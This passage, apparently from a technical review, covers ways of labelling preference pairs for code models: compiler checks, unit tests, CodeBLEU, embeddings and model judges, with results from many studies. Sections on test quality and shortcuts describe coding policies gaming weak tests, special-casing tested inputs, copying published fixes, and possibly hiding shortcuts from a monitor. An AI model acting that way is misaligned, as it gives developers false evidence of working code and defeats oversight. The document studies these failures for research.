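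The weight shrinks as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. Because the compiler-based label always favors the program that compiles, the loss on every pair can keep falling throughout training. The encoder's influence is therefore greatest in a short training run, when the pairs with high weights have changed the policy and the others have had little effect. A developer who trusted the encoder more could discard pairs with strongly negative $d_s$, but this would give the encoder some influence over the labels.

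### What the CTO experiments found

Wu and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which a translation passed every test. The table shows their results averaged over the six translation directions.

| Model and benchmark | Fine-tuned only | Compiler labels only | No compiler labels | Full CTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, TransCoder-Test | 79.6% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval-X | 66.6% | 68.3% | 66.3% | 69.6% |
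| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TransCoder-Test | 86.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval-X | 75.7% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 77.7% |

Compiler labels alone improved on fine-tuning by a modest 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, and adding the score of meaning gave a further 1.3 to 1.7. The paper reports one score for each setting and doesn't measure variation between runs, and a single HumanEval-X task changes the score in one direction by 0.6 points. The gains are consistent across two models and two benchmarks, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation, but the results are not independent because the benchmarks reuse the same tasks across directions.

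The column without compiler labels does not isolate the compiler's contribution as a source of labels, because that variant also builds its pairs differently. It uses reference translations as the chosen outputs and drops the closest-match step. Its rejected outputs are ones that do not match the reference, with the dataset's example test as an additional signal. A cleaner experiment would keep the same ten candidates and matching rule, and replace only the compilation result with the result of the example test.

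Even the comparison between compiler labels alone and the full method may be confounded by a difference in how strongly the two versions keep the policy close to the reference model. The loss multiplies $\Delta$ by $\beta$ without the score of meaning, and by $2\beta$ in the full method with $w = 0.5$. The paper does not report whether Wu and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ to offset this.

Another experiment kept the full loss but replaced the encoder's score with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles the reference translation in text and structure. The averages on the two benchmarks were 80.9% and 68.6% for CodeLlama-7B, and 88.4% and 76.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On TransCoder-Test, CodeBLEU was no better than compiler labels alone. The encoder's score beat CodeBLEU by 0.9 to 1.9 points with the same form of loss, so the benefit probably comes from what the encoder measures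 and not from the changed constants.

The gains from compiler labels also do not increase with the compiler's strictness. Averaged over both models and benchmarks, they were 2.0 points for translations into Python, 1.3 for Java and 0.9 for C++. If the labels worked by teaching each language's type rules, the gains should run in the reverse order, because Python's compiler enforces the fewest. Perhaps the fine-tuned models often left fragments of C++ or Java syntax in their Python, which even a parser would reject. Compile rates before and after training would show whether the labels reduced compilation errors or improved the programs in some other way.

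The choice of training method made a larger difference than the score of meaning. Wu and colleagues applied PPOCoder, Shojaee and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, to their fine-tuned CodeT5. PPOCoder also rewards compilation, along with resemblance to the reference, but it lowered CodeT5's average on TransCoder-Test from 71.7% to 56.2%, while CTO raised it to 74.0%. Wu and colleagues also tried IPO and SimPO, two variants of DPO. Both did reasonably well in most translation directions but roughly halved C++-to-Java accuracy on HumanEval-X. With CodeLlama-7B, SimPO reduced it from 82.9% to 41.5%. Wu and colleagues do not explain the drop. Likelihood displacement could have caused it, as could a change in output format that stopped the test software from running the code.

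### Ordering pairs by type of error

A compiler or interpreter reports whether a program failed and what went wrong. CTO discards the error messages, but *AP2O-Coder* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide the order in which the model trains on the pairs, which it labels with unit tests.

The policy writes many solutions to each problem in a Python set, and tests separate the solutions that pass from those that fail. The Python interpreter then assigns each failure a type, such as `SyntaxError`, `KeyError` or a wrong result. Training targets one type at a time, in order of frequency. At each stage, the rejected outputs have that type of error, and the chosen outputs are random passing solutions to the same problems.

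The model's weaknesses change as it learns, so the researchers regularly test it on a small set of separate problems and replay earlier failures of the types it still produces. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 81.8% of problems before training, 83.5% after ordinary DPO, and 85.4% after training on errors from most to least frequent with replay. Without replay, the same ordering reached only 82.1%, so sorting the pairs by error type was not enough on its own to beat ordinary DPO.

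The best order depended on the model. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder scored 61.5% when training started with rare errors and 56.5% when it started with common ones. CodeLlama-34B did better starting with common errors, scoring 49.6% rather than 47.9%. The method needed between 4% and 60% as many pairs as ordinary DPO to reach its best result, but a developer would have to try both orders on validation problems, which offsets part of that saving in data.

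The error types can also be uninformative. In the one training run that the researchers describe in detail, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B initially failed 19 validation problems. Most of these failures were wrong results, where the program ran normally but returned the wrong answer, so the interpreter had no more specific error to report. For a model at this level, only a test with a known answer can reveal most of the remaining errors.

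## Labelling by unit tests

Unit tests can catch the wrong results that a compiler cannot detect, but they miss some faults, and some tests expect the wrong answer.

### From test results to pairs

The simplest rule pairs a program that passes every test with a program that fails at least one. Most problems have several programs of each kind, so developers must also choose which to pair. Gee and colleagues drew a new random pair for each problem before each pass through the data. This trained the policy on many solutions to the same problem, which reduced overfitting.

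Another rule prefers the program with the higher pass rate, which is the share of tests it passes. This gives pairs even when no program passes every test. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), one model wrote both the programs and the tests, and at first only 45% of problems had a program that passed all the model's tests. The researchers tried to use more of the data by accepting programs with high but imperfect pass rates, but fewer pairs of higher quality gave better results. One looser rule produced more pairs but made the model significantly worse.

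### When a test label is sound

A test is valid if every correct program passes it. Under either rule, the rejected output has failed at least one test, so if all the tests are valid, it is wrong and the label cannot be inverted. The chosen output may be wrong too, since passing a finite set of tests does not prove a program correct.

An invalid test removes this guarantee. Suppose one test for the array-minimum problem uses the array 4, 1, 7 and expects 4. Every correct program returns 1 and fails, while Translation I, which always returns the first element, passes. If developers require a chosen program to pass every test, all their chosen programs for this problem will be wrong, and every pair that rejects a correct program will have an inverted label.

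Many invalid tests do less damage, because no program passes them and the problem yields no pairs. The danger is greatest when the policy tends to make the same mistake as the test's author, which seems more likely if a similar language model wrote the test. Other tests are too strict, such as one that requires an error message the task never mentions. Both programs in a pair may then be correct, and the label trains the policy on an irrelevant detail.

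Comparing pass rates is more tolerant of a single invalid test. If one test in ten is invalid, a correct program still scores 90% and loses only to a program that passes all ten. The rule is weaker when both programs fail some tests. If the tests are valid, both programs are then wrong, and their order depends on the mix of tests. Suppose the smallest element comes first in eight of ten test arrays. Translation I passes eight tests. A program that scans the whole array but has `>` where it needs `<` returns the largest element, so it fails all ten, although changing one character would make it correct. The label favours Translation I and so trains the policy towards the worse algorithm, although it is not inverted in the strict sense.

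Invalid tests are common in tasks based on real software projects. In these tasks, the model writes a patch, a set of changes to existing code, and developers often wrote the tests for their own fix. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had already screened. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), engineers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the benchmark's earlier version. Some of those repairs fixed other problems, such as tests that were too easy to exploit.

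A correct patch that fails a test shows that the test is too strict, so auditors don't have to rely on opinion. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged any part of a test that might reject a correct patch. Coding agents then wrote a patch that followed the task statement but differed from the reference patch in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on it. When the tests failed, the auditors usually tried to repair the task by adding the missing requirement to its statement. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the auditors' checks.

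### How many errors the tests miss

Valid tests still accept a wrong program if they miss its fault. The table gives the probability that random tests all miss it, calculated with the earlier formula $(1-\delta)^m$.

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | 3 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | 750 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 0.05% |
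| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

The columns roughly match four widely used test suites. MBPP has about 3 tests per problem and HumanEval about 10. The EvalPlus project generated more tests for the same problems to create MBPP+, with about 105 per problem, and HumanEval+, with about 748.

*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* reports that the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 76.9% of MBPP problems according to the original tests, but 62.9% when the extra tests were included. On HumanEval, its score fell from 61.6% to 53.0%. The extra tests therefore rejected about 18% of the MBPP programs and 14% of the HumanEval programs that the original tests had accepted. Some of these programs may have been correct, because the extra tests also contain mistakes. EvalPlus has removed 21 of 399 MBPP problems as broken.

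Random tests are most likely to miss faults that affect few inputs. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs passes three random tests one time in eight, but passes ten only about one time in a thousand. With more tests, the wrong programs labelled as chosen are therefore mostly close to correct, and the policy can still learn something useful from them. But a rare fault can be serious, such as one in a security check that fails only on inputs an attacker would pick.

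### Finding the faulty lines

*Focal Preference Alignment* makes two objections to labels based on pass rates. A program with a high pass rate may contain a serious bug, while one with a low pass rate may need only a small correction. Each preference pair also presents two whole programs without marking which lines caused the failure, so training changes the probability of many tokens unrelated to the error.

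The researchers' remedy, Target-DPO, builds pairs by debugging:

1. GPT-4o writes a programming task, a solution and a set of tests.
2. If the solution fails, a model revises it using the error messages, up to five times. The share of solutions that passed rose from 36.7% at first to 67.5%.
3. The version that finally passes becomes the chosen output, and a random earlier version becomes the rejected one.
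4. Software compares the two versions line by line and marks the lines that differ.
5. Training uses all of the chosen program but only the marked lines of the rejected one.

The last step replaces $\log \rho(y_l)$ in the DPO loss with

$$\sum_{t \in D} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})},$$

where $y_{l,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of the rejected program, $y_{l,<t}$ is everything before it, and $D$ is the set of positions in the marked lines. In ordinary DPO, code that both programs share at the start cancels out of the loss. Here it counts only on the chosen side, so training makes the shared code more likely. Target-DPO is therefore partly a form of fine-tuning on correct programs, which should also make it less prone to the fall in the probability of chosen outputs that ordinary DPO can cause.

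After filtering, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the remaining 59,000 or so pairs and averaged its scores over nine measures on four families of benchmarks. The average rose from 43.9% to 55.3% with Target-DPO but fell to 41.1% with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. Their reproduction of Gee and colleagues' method, which pairs sampled solutions, reached 48.9%.

Most of the improvement probably came from the correct programs. In a separate comparison on seven measures, fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone raised the average from 52.1% to 63.2%. A version of Target-DPO with an added fine-tuning term reached 65.3%, so the rejected programs and the marked lines contributed about 2 points of the 13-point gain.

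Nechnech and colleagues later tested Target-DPO on three smaller models that already had extensive instruction training. On two difficult benchmarks, BigCodeBench Hard and LiveCodeBench, Target-DPO beat ordinary DPO in one of the six comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Models that have already seen many good answers may gain less from Target-DPO's fine-tuning effect. The training data may also have affected the results, because Target-DPO used its own 59,000 pairs.

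Nechnech and colleagues showed that tests can locate an error if they check each function separately. In failing programs, they replaced the functions that had failed their tests with versions from the reference solution, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing randomly selected functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

Testing functions separately also exposed faults that the original tests had missed. For a model with three billion parameters, the researchers recorded 1,397 cases in which a program passed its test suite but one of its functions failed its own tests. When they excluded these cases from the function labels, the model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 11.9%, close to the 11.6% it scored without function labels. Much of the benefit of function labels seems to have come from correcting labels on programs that had passed.

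### Training the same model on weak and strong tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much a model is harmed by training on verdicts from a test suite that accepts wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses in writing before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. The model wrote eight programs at a time for each MBPP task, and training reinforced the programs that passed relative to those that failed. One version used the original MBPP tests to set the reward, about 3 per task, and the other replaced them with about 105 EvalPlus tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks and the 5 random seeds. Zhang trained each version for 400 steps per seed, then evaluated both on 292 other tasks using the EvalPlus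 tests.

During training, the model with the weak tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward, but this did not reflect greater ability. The weak tests also did little measurable harm. On the held-out tasks, the model trained on the strong tests led by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), and Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small. Both models improved on the original, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks.

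About 15% of the programs that the weak tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of them and found that 47.57% were wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, supplied inputs that the task did not allow, required a convention that the task left open, or hit a time limit. So only about 7% of all rewarded programs were wrong.

The 47.57% is less certain than the main result. Zhang labels it exploratory, and its 95% interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. An earlier version of the audit rules gave 68.84%, and the figure fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests. A developer who counted every failure on the extra tests as a wrong program would have counted about twice as many as Zhang did.

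The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the model already made, without teaching it new ones. Untrained models produced many of the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. This is partly because a correct program and a wrong one that passes receive equal rewards when they are in the same group of eight, so training does not favour the wrong one. In about 12% of groups with at least one pass, every passing program was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong programs. Preference pairs built from the same tests would also not favour a wrong program that passes over a correct one, because two passing programs never form a pair.

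Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training (1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order). False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on tasks where this audit had found a problem, compared with 2.1% on the others. Eighteen of the 250 tasks produced about half of all false positives, so a developer could remove many of them by repairing a few test suites.

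This audit needs the stronger tests for comparison, and a developer who already has them for every task could train on them instead. The audit is more useful when the stronger tests are too slow to run throughout training, or when someone can check a few sampled solutions by hand and wants to know which tasks need better tests.

Zhang got similar results with two other small models. Of the false positives, 45.37% were really wrong for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 62.78% for Llama-3.2-1B, although Zhang audited the Llama programs less thoroughly. The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. Zhang also trained these two models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, but a modest increase could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

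All models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and all tasks were short Python problems. Five seeds were too few to reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. A larger model might learn to exploit weak tests, especially on long tasks that offer more ways to do so. Results could also differ for training on preference pairs, since developers often build the pairs once and reuse them, so the same wrong program may be the chosen output many times.

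### Wrong patches in larger software tasks

Rajan studied how often the tests in larger tasks accept a wrong patch. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

The first version of the audit reported that 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch. When Rajan added the comparison with the reference patch, he found that three of the 14 had accepted only the correct fix, which reduced the figure to 22.4%. Both figures are for Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. In R2E-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents, between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result accepted a wrong patch.

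These percentages depend on the method. Rajan showed part of the reference patch to the attacker, and without it the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be acceptable. If we count only differences on inputs that the task describes, the rates are 8.2% for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one.

An attack shows what the tests would allow, but a policy may rarely write such patches. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches from attempts that other researchers had used to train a coding agent. They had kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests had served as labels. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the task described. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. The same procedure gave 5.4% for a training set based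 on R2E-Gym, and a similar one gave 2.3% for a newer set from Nvidia.

The 6.9% is close to the share of wrong programs I would infer from Zhang's percentages, though the tasks and methods were very different. No person checked Rajan's verdicts, and a second model's review of the same patches would have put the figure somewhat higher. Some of the wrong patches were incomplete fixes, and others detected the tested cases and handled only those.

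Adding tests is the natural way to fix a suite that accepts wrong patches, but Rajan found that language models often write bad ones. A model wrote 111 tests to catch particular wrong patches. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Adding these tests without checking them would have made the suite reject correct solutions, replacing some false positives with false negatives.

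A new test should pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one. Rajan first asked a language model whether each test would catch the wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of the model's positive verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. Running each test on both patches avoids these errors. An expanded version of the audit used this check and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

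Tests can still accept wrong patches after careful repair. After engineers had spent 404 hours repairing the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Rajan sampled 100 of the tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch from a single round of attacks.

### Shortcuts that tests cannot detect

Test suites for software tasks normally check only the final code, so they accept a correct patch even if the agent copied it from the published solution. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team addressed this problem separately from poor tests.

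To find poor tests, the team built an agent that reads a task, explores its code and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Compared with human annotations, the best version's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 91% for judging clarity and 81% for judging whether the tests matched. When the team trained a policy only on tasks the agent approved, the policy's results improved on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on a third. Poor tasks were especially common among those the policy never solved, so a task with no successful attempts may have faulty tests instead of being difficult.

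To detect shortcuts, the team used a monitor that examines the commands, network access and edits behind each patch. Training penalized attempts that the monitor flagged, and the team added new patterns to the monitor as the policy's behaviour changed. Solutions that relied on shortcuts almost disappeared, and legitimate ones became more common. The paper's introduction attributes these results to the task filter and the monitor together, but the table reporting them compares training with and without the monitor.

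The unmonitored policy passed more tests but solved far fewer tasks legitimately, so choosing by test results alone would have favoured the wrong model. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, its total pass rate was 68.8% (40.22% clean and 28.57% flagged), compared with 61.1% for the monitored policy (60.53% clean and 0.56% flagged).

These figures depend on the monitor's accuracy. The team counted a solution as clean if the monitor did not flag it, so a policy that had learned to hide its shortcuts would also appear to have improved. Updating the monitor makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Developers who build preference pairs from agents' attempts face the same problem and could reduce it by excluding flagged attempts from the chosen outputs.

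### Whether tests make better labels than compilers

The best reason to prefer tests to compilers is that tests check what a program does. A program that always returns zero compiles, but it fails almost any sensible test. Zhang's data give a rough idea of the difference. In the run with three weak tests, about 40% of the programs failed even those. Most of the failing programs presumably compiled, since Python's compiler checks little beyond syntax, so a compilation check would have accepted many more wrong programs than the three tests did.

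Tests can also yield more pairs than compiler checks once a model is good at writing code that compiles. By the same calculation as for compile rates, ten candidates per task would give a usable pair on about 90% of tasks if 80% of candidates pass the tests, but on only 26% if 97% compile and the compiler provides the labels. Both figures would be lower in practice because tasks vary in difficulty.

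If a compiler rejects a program in the right environment, the program is certainly faulty as written. Better tests cannot fully match this advantage, because a correct program can still fail them. The audits show that correct programs often fail tests in software tasks. Tests can also be scarce, as they were in Wu and colleagues' training data.

That shortage is easier to overcome in translation than in most other tasks, because the source program can act as the reference implementation. A developer can generate a new input and run the source program to get the expected output instead of writing it by hand, which avoids many of the mistakes that make tests invalid. The inputs still have to be ones the program is meant to handle, and they have to reach its unusual cases. The two languages may also legitimately differ, for instance in how they round numbers. Even so, a developer can usually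 obtain many tests this way, although doing so requires running more code.

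## Labelling by learned judges and similarity scores

Sometimes developers cannot run a program to test it, because its libraries are missing or setting up a large project takes too long. They can still estimate from the text whether the program does what it should. They can measure how much it overlaps with a reference implementation, measure the distance between learned embeddings of two programs, or use a language model to judge the program. All three methods give a result for any text, even a program like Translation II that does not compile.

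### Overlap with a reference implementation

CodeBLEU, the best-known overlap measure for code, averages four scores between 0 and 1:

- how many of the program's sequences of one to four tokens also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the program is shorter;
- the same score with extra weight for keywords such as `if` and `return`;
- how many branches of the reference's syntax tree also occur in the program's;
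- how many of the reference's data-flow links, which record where each variable's value comes from, also occur in the program.

Take this reference implementation for the array-minimum problem:

```
int m = A[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (A[i] < m) m = A[i];
return m;
```

If we change the second `<` to `>`, the program returns the largest element. This affects one of the 41 tokens, two of the 40 two-token sequences, three of the 39 three-token sequences and four of the 38 four-token sequences, so the first score is still 0.94. The syntax tree keeps its shape and each value still comes from the same variables, so the last two scores stay at about 1. The average is roughly 0.97.

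The line `return *min_element(A, A + n);` is a correct solution, but its first score is close to 0 because it shares only one two-token sequence with the reference and none of three or more tokens. A developer who labelled this pair by CodeBLEU would choose the program that returns the maximum and reject the one that returns the minimum.

Similarity scores are more informative when correct programs tend to look alike, as in a line-by-line translation, but they are a poor guide when the policy can choose its own algorithm. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared several rewards on the same models. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder for passing tests raised its HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%, while rewarding it for similarity lowered the score.

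### Distance between embeddings

Developers can also compare the embeddings an encoder gives two programs, and treat a small angle between them as a sign of similar meaning. A good encoder can place a sorting program near a scanning program that solves the same problem, even though they share little text. But every embedding has the same length, so it can leave out a small but important difference between programs.

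For example, `total += x; x *= 2;` and `x *= 2; total += x;` contain the same two statements in a different order. If `total` starts at 0 and `x` at 3, the first sets `total` to 3 and the second sets it to 6. An encoder that mainly captures which operations occur will give them almost the same embedding.

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) introduced CETBench, a benchmark whose program changes include reordered statements, in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. They tested ASTNN, a 2019 network that encodes programs statement by statement and then classifies pairs. It classified every pair as equivalent when trained on unaltered programs. Training on altered programs raised its accuracy only to 50.7%, with equivalent and inequivalent pairs weighted equally, compared with 50% for random guessing. Newer encoders probably do better, especially if developers train them on subtly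 altered programs, as in CTO.

Developers can avoid judging whether programs are equivalent by constructing programs whose relationship they already know. Wu and colleagues, who studied preferences between groups of low-level programs, compiled the same C code at different optimization levels. The resulting programs differ in text but behave the same, unless the compiler has a bug. They then altered these programs to get inequivalent ones. This method produces training examples with reliable labels, but it cannot label a translation that the policy writes.

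### A language model's verdict

Developers use a language model as a judge by showing it two programs, or a task and one program, and asking for a yes or no. They can also turn the answer into a score. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer YES if a coding agent had solved its task and NO otherwise. The score is the probability the model assigns to YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

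A judge can follow what a program does step by step, but it may get a detail wrong. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. Two programs were meant to check whether one swap is enough to sort an array. One looked up an element with the library function `binarySearch`, which may return any matching position if the array contains duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini assumed the function would return a particular position and wrongly judged the programs equivalent.

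Labels from similarity scores and judges can be inverted, unlike labels from a compiler or valid tests. A similarity score can be low for a correct program and high for a wrong one, and a judge can answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Both errors can occur in the same pair, in which case the wrong program is labelled as the better one.

### How well models judge equivalence

CETBench measures both kinds of error. Oza and colleagues took pairs of Python solutions to programming-contest problems and applied up to five small changes to each pair. Every type of change has a harmless and a harmful version. For instance, the harmless version of one change rewrites `a < b` as `not (a >= b)`, while the harmful version rewrites it as `a >= b`. The researchers ran tests to confirm the effects. The table shows how often models gave the right verdict.

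| Model | Same program, one copy broken | Same program, harmless changes | Different solutions, one broken | Different solutions, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.5% | 98.0% | 39.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 54.8% |

The small Qwen model called most broken copies equivalent, so a policy could get its approval with code that only looks right. GPT-5.1 found nearly all the broken programs but also rejected 45% of the equivalent pairs in the last column. This makes its 92.6% in the column before less impressive, because a judge that tends to answer "different" will often be right about broken programs without finding the fault. When Oza and colleagues read models' written reasoning, they often found that the model had answered correctly but cited the difference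 in algorithm and did not mention the inserted error. Preference labels from such a judge would train the policy away from correct solutions that differ from the reference.

Fine-tuning can improve a judge considerably. After Oza and colleagues trained the Qwen model on a mixture of altered and unaltered pairs, it identified 82.7% of broken copies, up from 30.5%, and still accepted 96.5% of the harmless changes.

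Sun and colleagues studied a task closer to code translation. Their dataset, PolyHuman, pairs solutions that people wrote independently in C++, Java and Python. They count two solutions as equivalent if both pass the contest's tests. On pairs in different languages, o4-mini correctly classified 81% to 85% of the equivalent pairs and 87% to 93% of the others. Three of the nine models, including Mistral-7B, answered "equivalent" almost every time. They would score about 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so overall accuracy may not show that a judge accepts nearly everything.

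On harder problems, o4-mini judged both equivalent and inequivalent pairs less accurately. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted as equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of inequivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. It also accepted more inequivalent pairs when their CodeBLEU similarity was high, so combining this judge with CodeBLEU would partly count the same evidence twice.

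The verdicts also varied between runs. When Sun and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on 900 pairs, its answer changed on 162 (18%). Taking the majority of three answers helps with these errors but not with consistent ones. On 81 pairs, at least two of the three answers disagreed with the dataset, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash also got 24 of these wrong. In at least 17 of the 81, however, the error was in the dataset. Most of these problems allowed several valid answers, so two correct programs could print different results. For such problems, a judge should be asked whether a program is correct, because requiring equivalence to a reference is too strict.

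The newest models are much stronger, at least at recognizing equivalent programs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, November 2026) tested five models on 100 program pairs in each of two invented languages. The first language uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations, and the second also reverses the conditions of loops and if-statements. GPT-6.1 Sol was right about every pair in both languages. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 99 pairs in the first language and 83 in the second. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model on this task, was right about 91 and 66.

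All these pairs were equivalent, so a judge that always answered "equivalent" would also have scored 100%. Some evidence about false positives comes from a smaller task in the study, in which the models checked individual steps of their own equivalence proofs. They accepted 27 of the 411 steps that an automatic solver had refuted (6.6%). Judging a whole program is harder than judging one step, so the false-positive rate for complete translations could well be higher.

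### Choosing between patches without running them

In software projects, a judge can save the work of building an environment and running tests for every patch. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing between the same patches. Two models each wrote 16 patches for every one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each method picked one patch per task, and the researchers checked it against the benchmark's hidden tests.

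| How the patch was chosen | Solved, Qwen3-32B | Solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar in text to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Running tests that a model wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to a patch by a stronger model | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Score from a judge model | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge model with a checklist for the task | 40.6% | 54.2% |
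| Hidden tests (upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

A judge that read only the task and the patch did slightly better than tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable 2025 model. This isn't evidence that judges are better than good tests. The hidden tests defined success, and the last row shows how much more a developer could gain by using them to choose a patch. But many projects lack such tests, so a developer may have to choose between a judge and model-written tests.

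Shum and colleagues trained their scoring model for this purpose and used it to pick the best of 32 attempts. This raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved from 51.6% to 62.0%, while the better of two methods that ran generated tests reached 54.6%. The scoring model learned from attempts labelled by test results, so it may have inherited some of those tests' errors. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that its scoring model was about as good as unit tests for choosing between programs, and ten times faster.

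Choosing the best attempt requires only the top of the ranking to be right, but preference pairs also depend on the order further down. AUC, a standard measure of ranking, is the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one. The final model of Shum and colleagues had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on attempts by two Qwen models. Using its scores to label random pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt would therefore invert 22% to 23% of the labels. This figure pools attempts at all tasks, so it could differ for two attempts at the same task. Pairing only the highest-scoring attempts with the lowest-scoring ones should reduce the share of inverted labels.

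The quality of the whole ranking also mattered in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two early scoring models that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the model with the lower AUC also gave less reliable estimates of the chance of success. Training with the higher-AUC model went smoothly, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. A developer who tested a judge only on how well it selects the best output could miss this difference.

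Models can also assess the tests themselves. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, without running any code, whether a new unit test works, covers more code and catches more deliberately inserted faults. Its average F1 score was 0.69. That might be good enough to discard some bad tests early, but not to replace running the rest.

### Strict rules and lenient judges

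The comparison between rules and judges is clearest in mathematics, because the final answer is usually short and has a reference. A rule-based checker extracts the answer, tidies it and compares it with the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four such checkers on correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their value. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures in two of the checkers. One of these two accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop at the end.

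Rules can also accept wrong answers. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted answers that were off by one if the correct value was 10,000 or more, and rejected them otherwise. Code tests that compare a program's output with an expected output need the same kinds of rules, so they can go wrong in these ways too.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies. It found that rules for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones. In one study, by Cai and colleagues, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

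To work out how these rates would affect preference pairs, suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, the verifier's errors are independent, and each pair has one accepted and one rejected answer.

| Chosen answer and rejected answer | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over wrong | 90.6% | 57.4% |
| Correct over correct | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Wrong over wrong | 0% | 23.0% |
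| Wrong over correct (inverted label) | 0% | 5.6% |

Only 5.6% of the judge's pairs are inverted, but more than a quarter of its chosen answers are wrong. The rule-based checker never chooses a wrong answer, and when it errs, it only prefers one correct answer to another. But if the rejected answers share a format, such as a final full stop, these errors train the policy to avoid that format.

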